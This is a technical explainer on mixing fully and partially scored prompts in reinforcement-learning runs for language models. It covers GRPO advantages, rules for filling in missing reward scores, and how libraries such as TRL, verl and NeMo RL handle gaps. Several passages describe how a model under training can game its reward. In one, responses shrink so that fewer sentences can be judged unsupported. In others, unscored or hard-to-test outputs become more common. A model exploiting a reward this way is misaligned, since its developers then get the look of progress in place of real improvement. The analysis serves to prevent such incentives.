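# Mixing fully scored and partially scored examples in one reinforcement-learning run

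## How responses are scored in a mixed run, and why some scores are missing

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in training a language model. The model writes responses to prompts, and a scorer gives each response a number called the reward. Training then updates the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward ones less likely. Early versions trained on a narrow task, such as summarization, and used one reward model for every prompt. Developers now often combine mathematics, programming, instruction following and open conversation in a single run because they want one model that can do all of them.

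Some prompts in a mixed run can't be given every score. A program can check the answer to an algebra problem against a reference answer, but a request for a birthday speech has no reference answer, so the response gets no correctness score. If the reward is a sum of several scores, such as correctness, style and length, some of the sums will be missing a score. The training code has to fill in the missing score or work around it, and that choice affects what the model learns and which kind of prompt it learns most from.

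### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt $x$, the model samples a group of responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$, which scorers then evaluate. A verifier checks a response against a reference answer, a set of tests or a proof. A reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, assigns a response a number without using a reference. A judge is a language model instructed to grade a response, often against written criteria.

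Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training tries to raise the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so the gradient of $J$ has to come from samples. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the usual solution from the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the gradient into an average over responses that the model itself produces:

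$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes $y$ more likely, and the reward sets the size of the move.

The formula is very noisy on its own. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, it pushes up the probability of every sampled response with a nonzero reward, including bad ones, and favors better responses only when averaged over many samples. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward reduces this noise. A baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 and the extra term is therefore $b \, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b \, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. A response becomes more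 likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the most common algorithm in the runs below, takes the baseline from the group and also divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j - \mu)^2}.$$

Every token of response $i$ receives the same $A_i$. The mean depends on the response because it includes the response's own reward, but before the division this only multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/G$ and doesn't change its direction. The division removes the scale of the reward, so a group whose rewards differ by hundredths gets advantages as large as a group whose rewards differ by whole points. If all the rewards in a group are equal, all its advantages are zero and the model learns nothing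 from that prompt in that step.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network, the value function, which learns during the run to predict the reward from a partial response. PPO therefore doesn't need a group of responses and can give each token its own advantage, but it requires training a network about as large as the model itself.

### Notation and a running example

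Let $r_{ik}$ be the score of response $i$ on reward component $k$, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that component. When all the scores exist, the total reward is

$$R_i = \sum_k w_k\, r_{ik}.$$

The observation mark $m_{ik}$ is 1 if the run obtained $r_{ik}$ and 0 otherwise. An example is fully scored if the run can compute all its reward components, and partially scored if it can compute only some. The formula for $R_i$ is undefined when any $m_{ik}$ is 0, and the policy gradient includes no rule for handling this case.

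The running example has two sources. Math prompts have a correctness score (0 or 1) and a style score (between 0 and 1), while chat prompts have only the style score. The weights are 1 for correctness and 0.5 for style. The table shows one group of four responses from each source. Both groups have the same style scores, and the totals leave out any missing score.

| Source | Response | Correctness | Style | Total | GRPO advantage |
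|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | +1.16 |
| Math | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | +0.80 |
| Math | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.80 |
| Math | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.16 |
| Chat | 1 | none | 0.8 | 0.4 | +1.34 |
| Chat | 2 | none | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.45 |
| Chat | 3 | none | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.45 |
| Chat | 4 | none | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.34 |

Style affects the advantage five times as much in the chat group as in the math group, even though its weight is the same in both. Responses 1 and 2 differ by 0.4 in style in each group, but this changes the advantage by 0.36 in the math group and 1.79 in the chat group because the standard deviation is 0.56 for math and 0.11 for chat. GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardizes each component before adding them, would give different numbers.

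### What published runs mix

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the fullest public account of a mixed run. The family's reasoning models trained on 104,869 prompts from four sources.

| Source | Prompts | Scorer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 30,186 | Rule-based comparison with a reference answer | 0 or 1 |
| Instruction following | 30,186 | Functions that check each constraint in the prompt | 1 if all constraints hold, otherwise 0 |
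| Code | 23,110 | Test cases | Share of tests passed, or 1 only if all pass (the team tried both) |
| Chat | 21,387 | Judge, with a reference answer where one exists | Between 0 and 1 |

Each prompt here has exactly one scorer, and the total reward is whatever that scorer returns, so no total is ever missing a term. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) formalizes the same arrangement as a list of pairs, each with a set of prompts and its own reward function. With this routing, the code never has to handle missing scores, but the scores may still not be comparable. A judge's 0.7 for a poem and a 0.7 for passing seven tests in ten enter the same batch as if they were in the same unit. The Olmo team also subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and drops groups whose rewards are all equal, sampling more prompts to refill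 the batch.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, is closer to the running example because some of its sources have several reward components. Reasoning and agent tasks receive a rule-based reward for the outcome, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. For general tasks, a generative reward model, which is a language model, grades each response by a rubric written for that prompt. DeepSeek trained on all these tasks in one stage, partly to avoid the forgetting that comes with training in several stages. Scoring can also vary within a single source. The search-agent data, the largest agent set at 50,275 tasks, consists mainly of questions with a checkable answer, but DeepSeek added prompts from its helpfulness data and had the generative reward model score responses by rubric.

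Over successive NVIDIA Nemotron models, a single training stage came to cover a wider mix of tasks. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) announced training on all environments at once, where an environment is a set of tasks together with the code that scores them. In practice, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) still had separate training for human preferences and for long software-engineering tasks, whose responses took so long to generate that they held up the rest. By June, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) had one stage that covered terminal use, software engineering, math, code, safety, chat and more. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from October, describes using verifiers and reward models in the same stage, with each response scored by the one assigned to its environment. Both of these later runs used a global batch of 8,192 and 16 responses per prompt.

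NeMo RL, NVIDIA's open training library, gives every example a task name, and a lookup table maps that name to an environment that returns the reward (NVIDIA, *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*). Each example also has a loss multiplier, which the data code can set to 0 for an invalid sample. Doing so removes the whole response from the loss, so the multiplier is coarser than the mark $m_{ik}$, which applies to one component of one response.

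Some developers avoid mixed runs. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that used only prompts whose answers a program could check, so that noise from a reward model could not dominate the gradient. DeepSeek used a mixed stage in its 2025 run but replaced it in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) with distillation, in which a final model learns from specialist models that were each trained separately with reinforcement learning.

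### Three causes of a missing score

Some scores are missing because the component does not apply to the prompt. A birthday speech, for example, has no correct answer to compare a response with. Whether a component applies can also vary between prompts from the same source, as in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The reward in that paper combines a rubric score $s_r$, an overall quality score $s_g$ and a code score $s_c$, which is the share of hard constraints (such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase) that a response meets. Many prompts contain no hard constraints, and for those the reward changes from $(s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g)/(2 + \alpha)$ to $(s_r + \alpha s_g)/(1 + \alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of overall quality. With $\alpha = 1$, the rubric counts for a third of the reward on a prompt with constraints and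 half on a prompt without.

In other cases the component applies, but developers lack the label or the money needed to score the response. A math problem from a web forum, for example, has a right answer even if nobody wrote it down. Developers can often fill such gaps before training starts. For several of its coding datasets, the Olmo team had models rewrite each problem and write a solution and tests. The team then ran the tests against the solution, kept the examples where more than 80% passed, and removed the failing tests from those examples. For part of the chat data, it used GPT-4.1 to extract reference answers from existing responses. Tests made this way can be wrong, so this approach replaces a missing score with one of uncertain quality.

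Whether to obtain a score can also be a design decision. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with PPO on 5,000 prompts, half competition math and half chat. In one run, a verifier scored the math half and a reward model scored the chat half. They divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them near the verifier's range. In a second run, the reward model scored everything. This run had no missing scores because the reward model doesn't use a reference answer and so works on any prompt.

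The run with the verifier scored higher on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems, by 81.0% to 78.6%, a difference of twelve problems. The run with the single reward model scored higher on OlympiadBench, a harder set, by 44.3% to 42.5%, and on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, by 54.0% to 46.5%. There was no real difference on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. So a score that exists for every prompt is a serious alternative to a more exact score that exists for half of them, at least for a small model and a short run. The comparison is weaker evidence about larger runs on harder problems, where a reward model that cannot distinguish a right answer from a plausible wrong one would probably do more harm.

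The remaining cause of missing scores is that the scorer fails, even though the component applies and the label exists. A test server may crash, a judge may write a paragraph without a grade, or a connection may drop. Code execution is especially prone to these failures. The Olmo team moved its tests to a cloud service because the tests for a single program could exceed hundreds of megabytes, more than its own machines could handle.

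It is easy to confuse a scorer that failed with a response that failed. Many runs have a rule for responses that can't be graded. For one of their verifiers, Yin and colleagues set a reward of −0.5 when it can't extract a final answer and 0 when the answer is wrong. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and search, gives no positive reward to invalid or truncated responses. In the separate video-training run in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, a response without exactly one well-formed block of reasoning gets a task reward of zero and an advantage of −5, even if its answer is right. None of these scores is missing, so $m_{ik} = 1$, because the developers decided what such responses deserve. A zero recorded because a server crashed is different, because nobody judged the response.

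A timeout may or may not justify a score of zero. Some of the Olmo test suites include cases meant to penalize inefficient programs, so a program that times out may deserve a zero. But a good program may also time out if the machine is overloaded. Unless the code records the cause of the timeout, the two cases look identical in the training log.

### Whole prompts, single responses, and chance

A gap can cover a whole group or only part of it. If a chat prompt has no reference answer, $m_{ik} = 0$ for all its responses. Reference answers, tests and rubrics belong to prompts, so components that do not apply and labels that do not exist nearly always produce whole-group gaps. Scorer failures usually affect single responses, though a broken test file affects a whole group. A team with a limited judging budget may also create gaps within groups on purpose by judging only four out of sixteen responses.

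It matters whether correctness is missing for a whole group or for only one response, because GRPO compares a response only with others to the same prompt. When it is missing for a whole group, the four totals still measure the same thing and rank the responses fairly by style, though how much that group should count relative to other groups is an open question. When correctness is missing for one response in a math group, its total measures something different from the other three. The group mean then combines two different measures, which makes all four advantages wrong.

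For gaps within a group it also matters whether chance alone decided which response lost its score. Here a score is missing at random if, for a given prompt, the probability of a gap is the same whatever the response says:

$$P(m_{ik} = 0 \mid x, y_i) = P(m_{ik} = 0 \mid x).$$

A machine that fails once in a thousand jobs, regardless of the job, fits this definition. If the probability changes with $y_i$, the gap depends on the response. (Statisticians use "missing at random" more broadly, for gaps whose probability depends only on recorded data. The text of a response is always on record, so even a gap that depends on length could qualify in their sense, and it would still distort a comparison within the group.)

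Scores missing at random reduce the available information but leave a fair sample, whereas the sample is skewed if the chance of a missing score depends on the response. For example, long programs time out more often than short ones, and agents that take many steps run into limits like the two hours per attempt in the software and search training of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. NeMo RL's optional filter for overlong responses deliberately excludes responses that hit the maximum length from the update, although their rewards still count in the baseline.

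A further danger is specific to reinforcement learning. Because the model writes the responses, training can change how often a score is missing if that depends on the response. Suppose the code gives a wrong answer a higher advantage when its correctness score is missing than when the score is zero. The update then makes wrong answers that cause a timeout more common.

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a study of rewards against factual errors in long answers, is close to an example of this. When an answer is malformed or too short to assess, its code skips the judge and returns a fixed penalty. The researchers included the length check because one model's responses shrank sharply within a few steps in early runs that rewarded only factual support. The responses shrank because a shorter answer has fewer sentences that can turn out to be unsupported, so without a penalty the safest answer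 would have been one too short to judge.

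## When a score is missing for every response to a prompt

When a chat prompt has no reference answer, none of the responses in its group has a correctness score. This is the simplest gap to handle, because all the responses are still scored on the same components. Let $O$ be the set of components observed for the prompt. Training code can compute the total in four ways, shown in the table for the chat group of the running example.

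| Rule | Total reward of response $i$ | Chat totals |
|---|---|---|
| Count the gap as zero | $\sum_{k \in O} w_k r_{ik} + \sum_{k \notin O} w_k \cdot 0$ | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Skip the component | $\sum_{k \in O} w_k r_{ik}$ | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Fill in a constant $c_k$ (here 0.5) | $\sum_{k \in O} w_k r_{ik} + \sum_{k \notin O} w_k c_k$ | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 |
| Divide by the observed weights | $\sum_{k \in O} w_k r_{ik} \,\big/ \sum_{k \in O} w_k$ | 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 |

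Counting a missing score as zero gives the same sum as skipping that component. Weng and colleagues used the division rule for prompts without hard constraints, leaving the code score out of both the sum and the divisor.

Under GRPO, it makes no difference whether every chat response gets a correctness score of 0 or 0.5, although 0.5 looks fairer because 0 is the score for a wrong answer.

### Why the constant cancels

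Let $C = \sum_{k \notin O} w_k c_k$ be the amount that the filling adds. It is the same for every response in the group, so the group mean rises by $C$ as well:

$$R_i' = R_i + C, \qquad \mu' = \mu + C.$$

The standard deviation depends only on distances from the mean, which have not changed, so $\sigma' = \sigma$. The advantage is therefore

$$A_i' = \frac{(R_i + C) - (\mu + C)}{\sigma} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma} = A_i.$$

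The proof holds even if $C$ differs between prompts. A developer could fill in a prompt's missing scores with a careful estimate of how often the model gets that kind of prompt right, and the advantages would be the same as if the developer had filled in zero.

The constant also cancels for any other baseline that is a weighted average of the group's own rewards, with weights that add up to 1. The open training library verl has several such baselines. Its RLOO option compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others, and its OPO option weights the mean by response length.

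Dividing by the sum of the observed weights, $W = \sum_{k \in O} w_k$, multiplies the totals by $1/W$ instead of shifting them. The mean and standard deviation scale by the same factor, so the GRPO advantages again stay the same. In a run that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, like the one in *Olmo 3*, the advantages are also multiplied by $1/W$. The chat group has $W = 0.5$, so the rule doubles its advantages.

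The proof doesn't hold if the code applies a nonlinear operation to the total before subtracting the mean. For example, NVIDIA's NeMo RL has an option that rescales rewards linearly and clamps them to a range (documented in *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*). If a developer filled in a correctness score of 1 and clamped totals at 1, all four chat responses would get a total of 1 and the style signal would be lost. The proof also requires at least two responses in the group. When a prompt has only one, verl's GRPO function sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so the constant stays in the advantage.

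### What the missing component does change

When a score is missing for every response to a prompt, the single value used to fill it in doesn't affect the GRPO advantages. The score's absence does affect them, because the remaining components then determine the entire standard deviation. One example compares four chat responses that have nearly equal style scores with four math responses scored, for simplicity, only on correctness.

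| Group | Scores | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Chat (style) | 0.50, 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 0, +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Math (correctness) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | +0.87, −0.87, +0.87, −0.87 |

These figures use a standard deviation with $G - 1$ in the denominator, which is PyTorch's default. Both verl and *grpo_trainer.py* in Hugging Face's TRL library use this default. With $G$ in the denominator, the advantages would be 1.41 for chat and 1 for math.

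The best chat response is reinforced more strongly than a correct math answer because of a lead of 0.02 in style. A full point of correctness changes the advantage by 1.73 (from −0.87 to +0.87), while 0.02 of style changes it by 1.22, so a point of style counts about 35 times as much as a point of correctness. The squared advantages add up to 3 in both groups, and to $G - 1$ in any group whose rewards are not all equal, however many components the run observed. A group scored on one component therefore gets as much total signal as a group scored on five, and all of it comes from that one component.

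The weight of the remaining component also drops out, because multiplying the style scores by 0.5 halves both their distances from the mean and their standard deviation. If a developer worried that style was crowding out correctness and cut its weight from 0.5 to 0.05, style would count for much less in the math groups but almost exactly as much as before in the chat groups. The weight still has a slight effect there only because the code adds a small number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This number is 0.0001 in TRL and 0.000001 in verl, so it matters only when the totals in a group are nearly identical.

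How much harm this does depends on whether a difference of 0.02 reflects a real difference in quality. If the judge reliably gives the better response the higher score, the division helps by amplifying a small but real difference. But if the judge would give the same response 0.50 on one call and 0.52 on the next, the model receives full-strength updates based on noise. Noise that is unrelated to the response averages out over many groups, but it makes the gradient less precise in the meantime.

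TRL's `scale_rewards` setting lets users divide by the standard deviation of the group (the default), by that of the whole batch, or not at all, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *GRPO Trainer*. The page cites *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* as finding that dividing by the group's standard deviation may bias training according to question difficulty. It also warns that without any division, the size of an update depends directly on the raw reward scale and the composition of the batch. In the example, turning off the division gives advantages of ±0.5 for math and, with a weight of 0.5 on style, at most 0.01 for chat, so the problem reverses and the chat prompts hardly train the model.

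### Baselines shared across prompts

Some algorithms do not compare a response with others to the same prompt. REINFORCE++, as verl implements it, subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The constant filled in for missing scores does not cancel here, because the batch mean also includes the math rewards, which the filling did not change.

Suppose a batch contains the two groups of the running example, with responses of equal length, and the code counts the missing correctness scores as zero. The math totals average 0.75 and the chat totals 0.25, so the batch mean is 0.5. Before the division, the chat advantages are −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.4, so the update lowers the probability of every chat response, including the best one. Replacing each missing score with 0.5 instead would raise the chat mean to 0.75, which happens to equal the math mean, and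 the chat advantages would become +0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and −0.15.

The all-negative version does not, on average, teach the model to avoid whatever it does on chat prompts. The chat advantage equals the properly centered advantage plus an offset $C_x$, here −0.25, that is the same for every response to prompt $x$. The offset acts like a baseline, so its expected contribution to the gradient is zero. When the offset lowers one response's probability, the others rise because the probabilities must add up to 1, and over many samples these changes cancel out.

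But these pushes balance only on average, and each sampled push adds noise. The mean squared advantage in the chat group is 0.0125 with proper centering and 0.075 with the offset. If the size of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is unrelated to the reward, the run with the offset would need roughly six times as many chat responses to estimate the gradient equally precisely.

PPO handles this offset better because its value function takes the prompt as input, so it can learn that chat prompts earn lower totals and subtract the difference. The offset stays in the advantages until the value function has learned this, and changing the constant halfway through a run would bring it back.

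### How an offset turns into a bias

The offset averages out to zero only if the responses are fresh samples from the current model and the offset counts equally for all of them. Real training code often breaks this condition. Suppose the code multiplies the contribution of each response by some factor $g(y)$ that depends on the response. Treating $g$ as a fixed function, the offset now contributes

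$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[C_x\, g(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[C_x\, g(y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of a run whose reward is $C_x\, g(y)$, so part of the training signal unintentionally rewards a large or small $g$.

The clearest case is the original GRPO loss, which divides each response's summed token terms by the response's length in tokens, so $g(y) = 1/|y|$. A negative offset then rewards long responses, and a positive offset rewards short ones. With $C_x = -0.25$, for example, a response of 100 tokens gets an accidental reward of −0.0025 and one of 500 tokens gets −0.0005. Hugging Face's documentation describes the same tendency and does not recommend this loss. TRL's default loss divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which depends very little on any one response. Another option divides by a fixed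 constant, which removes the effect.

Filtering by reward works the same way, with $g(y) = 1$ for responses the filter keeps and 0 for the rest. A positive offset rewards responses for passing the filter, and a negative offset penalizes them. The constant can also affect which responses pass. A rule that drops totals below 0.25 would remove two of the four chat responses if the missing score counts as zero, and none if it counts as 0.5. Filters on the spread within a group are safer, because a constant can't change the spread. For example, NeMo RL's dynamic sampling selects prompts whose rewards have a non-zero standard deviation, so it selects the same prompts whatever value replaces the missing score.

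Clipping matters when a run makes several updates on the same responses. PPO and GRPO track the ratio between a response's current probability and its probability when the model sampled it, usually token by token. A response stops contributing to the gradient once a positive advantage has raised this ratio above $1 + \epsilon$ or a negative one has lowered it below $1 - \epsilon$ ($\epsilon$ is 0.2 by default in TRL). If the offset is large enough to make all the chat advantages negative, responses whose probability has already fallen a lot are clipped. The update keeps lowering the probability of the others, which raises the probability of the clipped ones again. A large positive offset instead lowers the probability of the responses that have risen most. In both cases, the offset moves the model back toward its state at the start of the batch, and the model learns less from that source.

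Reusing samples for more than one update causes a problem even without clipping. After the first update, the model's parameters depend on the responses that the second update uses, so those responses are no longer a fresh sample from the current model and the pushes need not balance. With a single update per batch, which is TRL's default, neither this problem nor the clipping problem arises.

The algebra gives the direction of these biases, but their size in a real run depends on the offset, how often clipping or filtering occurs, and how much the responses vary in length. Subtracting each prompt's mean before any other step avoids all of them because it removes the offset. One of verl's REINFORCE++ variants does this by subtracting the group mean before standardizing over the batch.

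### What TRL does with a missing score

TRL explicitly supports missing scores. The code described here dates from April 2026, and Hugging Face has since released newer versions, including 1.10.0, so the details are worth checking against the current file.

Users give TRL a list of reward functions. Each function returns one number per response, or `None` where the reward does not apply. The trainer converts `None` to NaN ("not a number"), and ordinary arithmetic with a NaN produces another NaN. The `multi_objective_aggregation` setting determines what happens next.

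Under the default, `sum_then_normalize`, the code multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, leaving out NaN values, so a missing score counts as a raw zero. The documentation describes this as ignoring the `None` rewards, which is accurate enough when the whole group lacks the score and the code subtracts the group mean.

The constant still affects the advantages if the user sets `scale_rewards` to the batch option. TRL subtracts the group mean as before, but it divides by the standard deviation of all the raw totals in the batch, which includes the differences between prompts. Take a batch with the math group 1, 0, 1, 0 and the near-tied chat group from above, whose weighted totals are 0.25, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.24. Its standard deviation is 0.40. If the chat reward function returned a correctness score of 1 instead of `None`, the standard deviation would be 0.55, and every advantage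 in the batch, including those for math, would shrink by 27%. The balance between the sources would not change. AdamW, TRL's default optimizer, divides each step by a running measure of gradient size, so it cancels most of a steady change in scale, but not a change that varies with the share of chat prompts in each batch.

The other setting, `normalize_then_sum`, follows the method that Liu, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *GDPO*. The code standardizes each component within the group, using only the observed scores, then multiplies by the weights and adds. A missing score contributes zero at this stage, after the subtraction of the mean, so the gap counts as the mean of the observed scores. When the whole group lacks the component there is no mean to speak of, and the component simply adds nothing. (A final step standardizes the sums over the batch.)

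The two settings treat the remaining component very differently. Under `normalize_then_sum`, the style weight of 0.5 still applies in the chat group, and nothing within that group scales the result back up to compensate for the missing correctness score. The table shows the effect on chat's update share, which is its share of the batch's summed squared advantages and a rough measure of how much it influences the model. The batch consists of the math and chat groups from the running example. The division rule in the last row is included for comparison, but TRL does not offer it.

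| Treatment | Chat's update share |
|---|---|
| `sum_then_normalize`, group standard deviation (default) | 50% |
| `sum_then_normalize`, batch standard deviation or none | 4% |
| `normalize_then_sum` | 13% |
| Totals divided by the observed weights, no standard deviation | 26% |

Each of these options, including the default, determines how much chat counts, so none is neutral. The default makes each prompt count equally, regardless of which components the run could score. `normalize_then_sum` makes a prompt count for less if it has no score for a heavily weighted component, which suits a developer who chose the weights to reflect how much each kind of feedback matters.

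If every reward function returns `None` for a response, TRL logs a warning and continues. When this happens to a whole group, all its total rewards are zero, so its advantages are also zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The multi-task example in Hugging Face's documentation has this problem. It labels its programming prompts "code", but its reward function for programming checks for the label "coding". Both reward functions therefore return `None` for the programming prompts, which make up half of the total. A run built on that example would train only on the math prompts, and the warning would be the only sign of the problem.

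The training log can also be misleading. TRL averages each component over only the responses that have it, but it counts missing scores as zero when it computes the overall average reward. In the running example, the math totals average 0.75 and the chat totals average 0.25. If chat grows from half of the batch to three quarters, the logged average reward falls from 0.50 to 0.38 even though no response has become worse.

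### Other libraries

Swift, the training library of the Chinese model platform ModelScope, uses the same `None` convention as TRL. Its guide *Multi-Task Training* adds a task column to the dataset and passes it to every reward function. The math function scores the rows marked "math" and returns `None` for the rest, and the programming function does the reverse, so exactly one function applies to each prompt. Since Swift standardizes rewards over the responses to one prompt, any fixed number in place of `None` would cancel out, as would the weights of the two functions.

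NVIDIA's modified version of TRL, on the *GDPO* project page, replaces every NaN with zero before standardizing each component. If a component's score is missing for the whole group, the scores all become zero, so their mean is zero and the component contributes nothing, as in TRL's version. The two versions would give different advantages only when a component's score is missing for some responses in a group but not others.

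verl leaves the decision to the user. Its GRPO function takes a single number per response, so the user's scoring code has to combine the components and settle what a gap is worth before verl sees the reward. Its GDPO function takes the components separately, but the user must list their names in advance, and the run stops with an error if the batch lacks one of them. It has no rule for a component that exists for some prompts only. A NaN in a single response would spread through the group mean to the rest of the group, and from there through the batch-wide standardization to every advantage in the batch. Users of verl who mix math and chat therefore have to return some number for the correctness of a birthday speech, and for GRPO or GDPO any number will do, provided that all the responses to that prompt get the same one.

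## When a score is missing for only some responses to a prompt

Suppose the model writes four programs for one coding prompt, and the test server crashes after scoring one as right and one as wrong. The other two have no correctness score. GRPO compares the four responses with each other, so the value filled in for the missing scores determines where those two rank. If all four lacked the score, any value filled in for it would cancel out.

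The table shows three common rules applied to this group. The reward is correctness alone, and the standard deviation has $G - 1$ in the denominator.

| Rule | Scores compared | Right answer | Wrong answer | Each unscored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill with zero | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Fill with the observed mean | 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | +1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Drop the unscored responses | 1, 0 | +0.71 | −0.71 | not in the update |

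Filling with zero makes the unscored programs less likely, exactly as if they had failed their tests. The other two rules neither reinforce nor discourage them. (TRL's default setting also penalizes the unscored programs, while its `normalize_then_sum` setting does not.)

Filling with the observed mean gives the two scored programs larger advantages than dropping does, because adding values equal to the mean shrinks the group's standard deviation. The squared advantages sum to $G - 1 = 3$ with filling and $n - 1 = 1$ with dropping, where $n$ is the number of scored responses. With 16 responses, 4 of them scored, the sums are 15 and 3. Dropping therefore lowers a source's share of the update when its scorer often fails. Filling with the mean keeps that share constant, but all of it then comes from a few scored responses.

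A fixed constant such as 0.5 may look neutral too, but it isn't. If the observed scores have mean $\bar r$ and the code fills in $c$, an unscored response differs from the group mean by

$$c - \frac{n\bar r + (G-n)c}{G} = \frac{n}{G}\,(c - \bar r).$$

If a missing score is filled in with a constant $c$, the unscored response gets a positive advantage whenever $c$ exceeds the mean of the observed scores. On a hard prompt where three programs fail and one has no score, filling in 0.5 gives the failed programs −0.5 each and the unscored one +1.5, the same advantage it would get if it were the only correct program.

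When a reward has several components, dividing each total by the weights of the observed components is harmless if the whole group lacks the same component. If only some responses lack it, the division in effect fills in each missing score with that response's own average on the other components. In the running example's math group, response 3 is wrong and has a style score of 0.6, so its total divided by the weights is 0.2. If its correctness score is missing, the result rises to 0.6 because its style score is also used for correctness. Counting a missing score as zero can instead rate a response too low. If response 1, the best in the group, loses its correctness score, its total drops from 1.4 to 0.4, which is below the new group mean of 0.5.

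### The incentive each rule creates

Let $r$ be the score that a working scorer would have given and $m$ the observation mark. A run that fills gaps with a fixed $c$ then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[m\,r + (1-m)\,c\big] = \mathbb{E}[r] + \mathbb{E}\big[(1-m)(c-r)\big].$$

The last term is an accidental reward for being unscored. With $c = 0$, a right answer loses a full point when its score is missing and a wrong answer loses nothing. With $c = 0.5$, a right answer loses half a point and a wrong answer gains half a point.

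Replacing missing scores with a constant $c$ does little harm on average if the scores are missing at random. When a fraction $f$ of the scores for a prompt is missing regardless of the response, the run maximizes $(1-f)\,\mathbb{E}[r] + fc$. Before advantages are divided by the standard deviation, this multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - f$ and leaves its direction unchanged, whatever the value of $c$. Individual responses still get wrong advantages, which adds noise, but rare random failures, such as a server crashing on one job in a thousand, don't need an elaborate fix.

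Missing scores become a problem when the model can influence whether a response gets scored. The table shows how much the rule for handling them matters, using a hypothetical model with only three possible outcomes on a prompt (right, wrong and unscored), each with one adjustable logit that sets its probability. The unscored outcome starts at 20%, and the table gives its probability after one exact gradient step of size 1. The advantages subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation.

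| Starting probabilities | Fill with 0 | Fill with the observed mean, or drop | Fill with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt: 20% right, 60% wrong | 20.0% | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| Easy prompt: 60% right, 20% wrong | 15.9% | 18.7% | 17.7% |

On the hard prompt, the neutral rules make unscored responses more common. The update lowers the probability of wrong answers, and some of that probability moves to the unscored outcome because nothing in the update directly lowers it. On the easy prompt, right answers gain more probability than wrong answers lose, so unscored responses become less common under every rule, and fastest when missing scores are filled with zeros. A language model shares its parameters across outcomes and prompts, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the change.

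Under both neutral rules, a wrong answer avoids a penalty if it goes unscored. When every scored response to a prompt is wrong, using the observed mean removes this benefit, because the mean is zero and no response gets an advantage. Using a fixed 0.5 makes the benefit largest in that case, so the constant is the most dangerous choice for prompts the model can't yet solve.

### Timeouts, unparsable answers and judge refusals

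The least damaging rule depends on why the score is missing. For example, a programming problem might have two possible approaches, the slower of which exceeds the time limit in 40% of attempts, whether or not the program is correct.

| Approach | Truly right | Timeouts | Average with zeros | Average with 0.5 | Average of scored responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
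| Fast | 60% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Filling with zero steers the model toward the fast approach, even though that approach is right less often. This is the desired result if the time limit reflects a real requirement, but if the limit exists only to keep the test machines free, the model has learned to avoid programs that are hard to test. This can also happen with formal proofs, since a valid proof that takes 40 seconds to compile fails under a 30-second limit.

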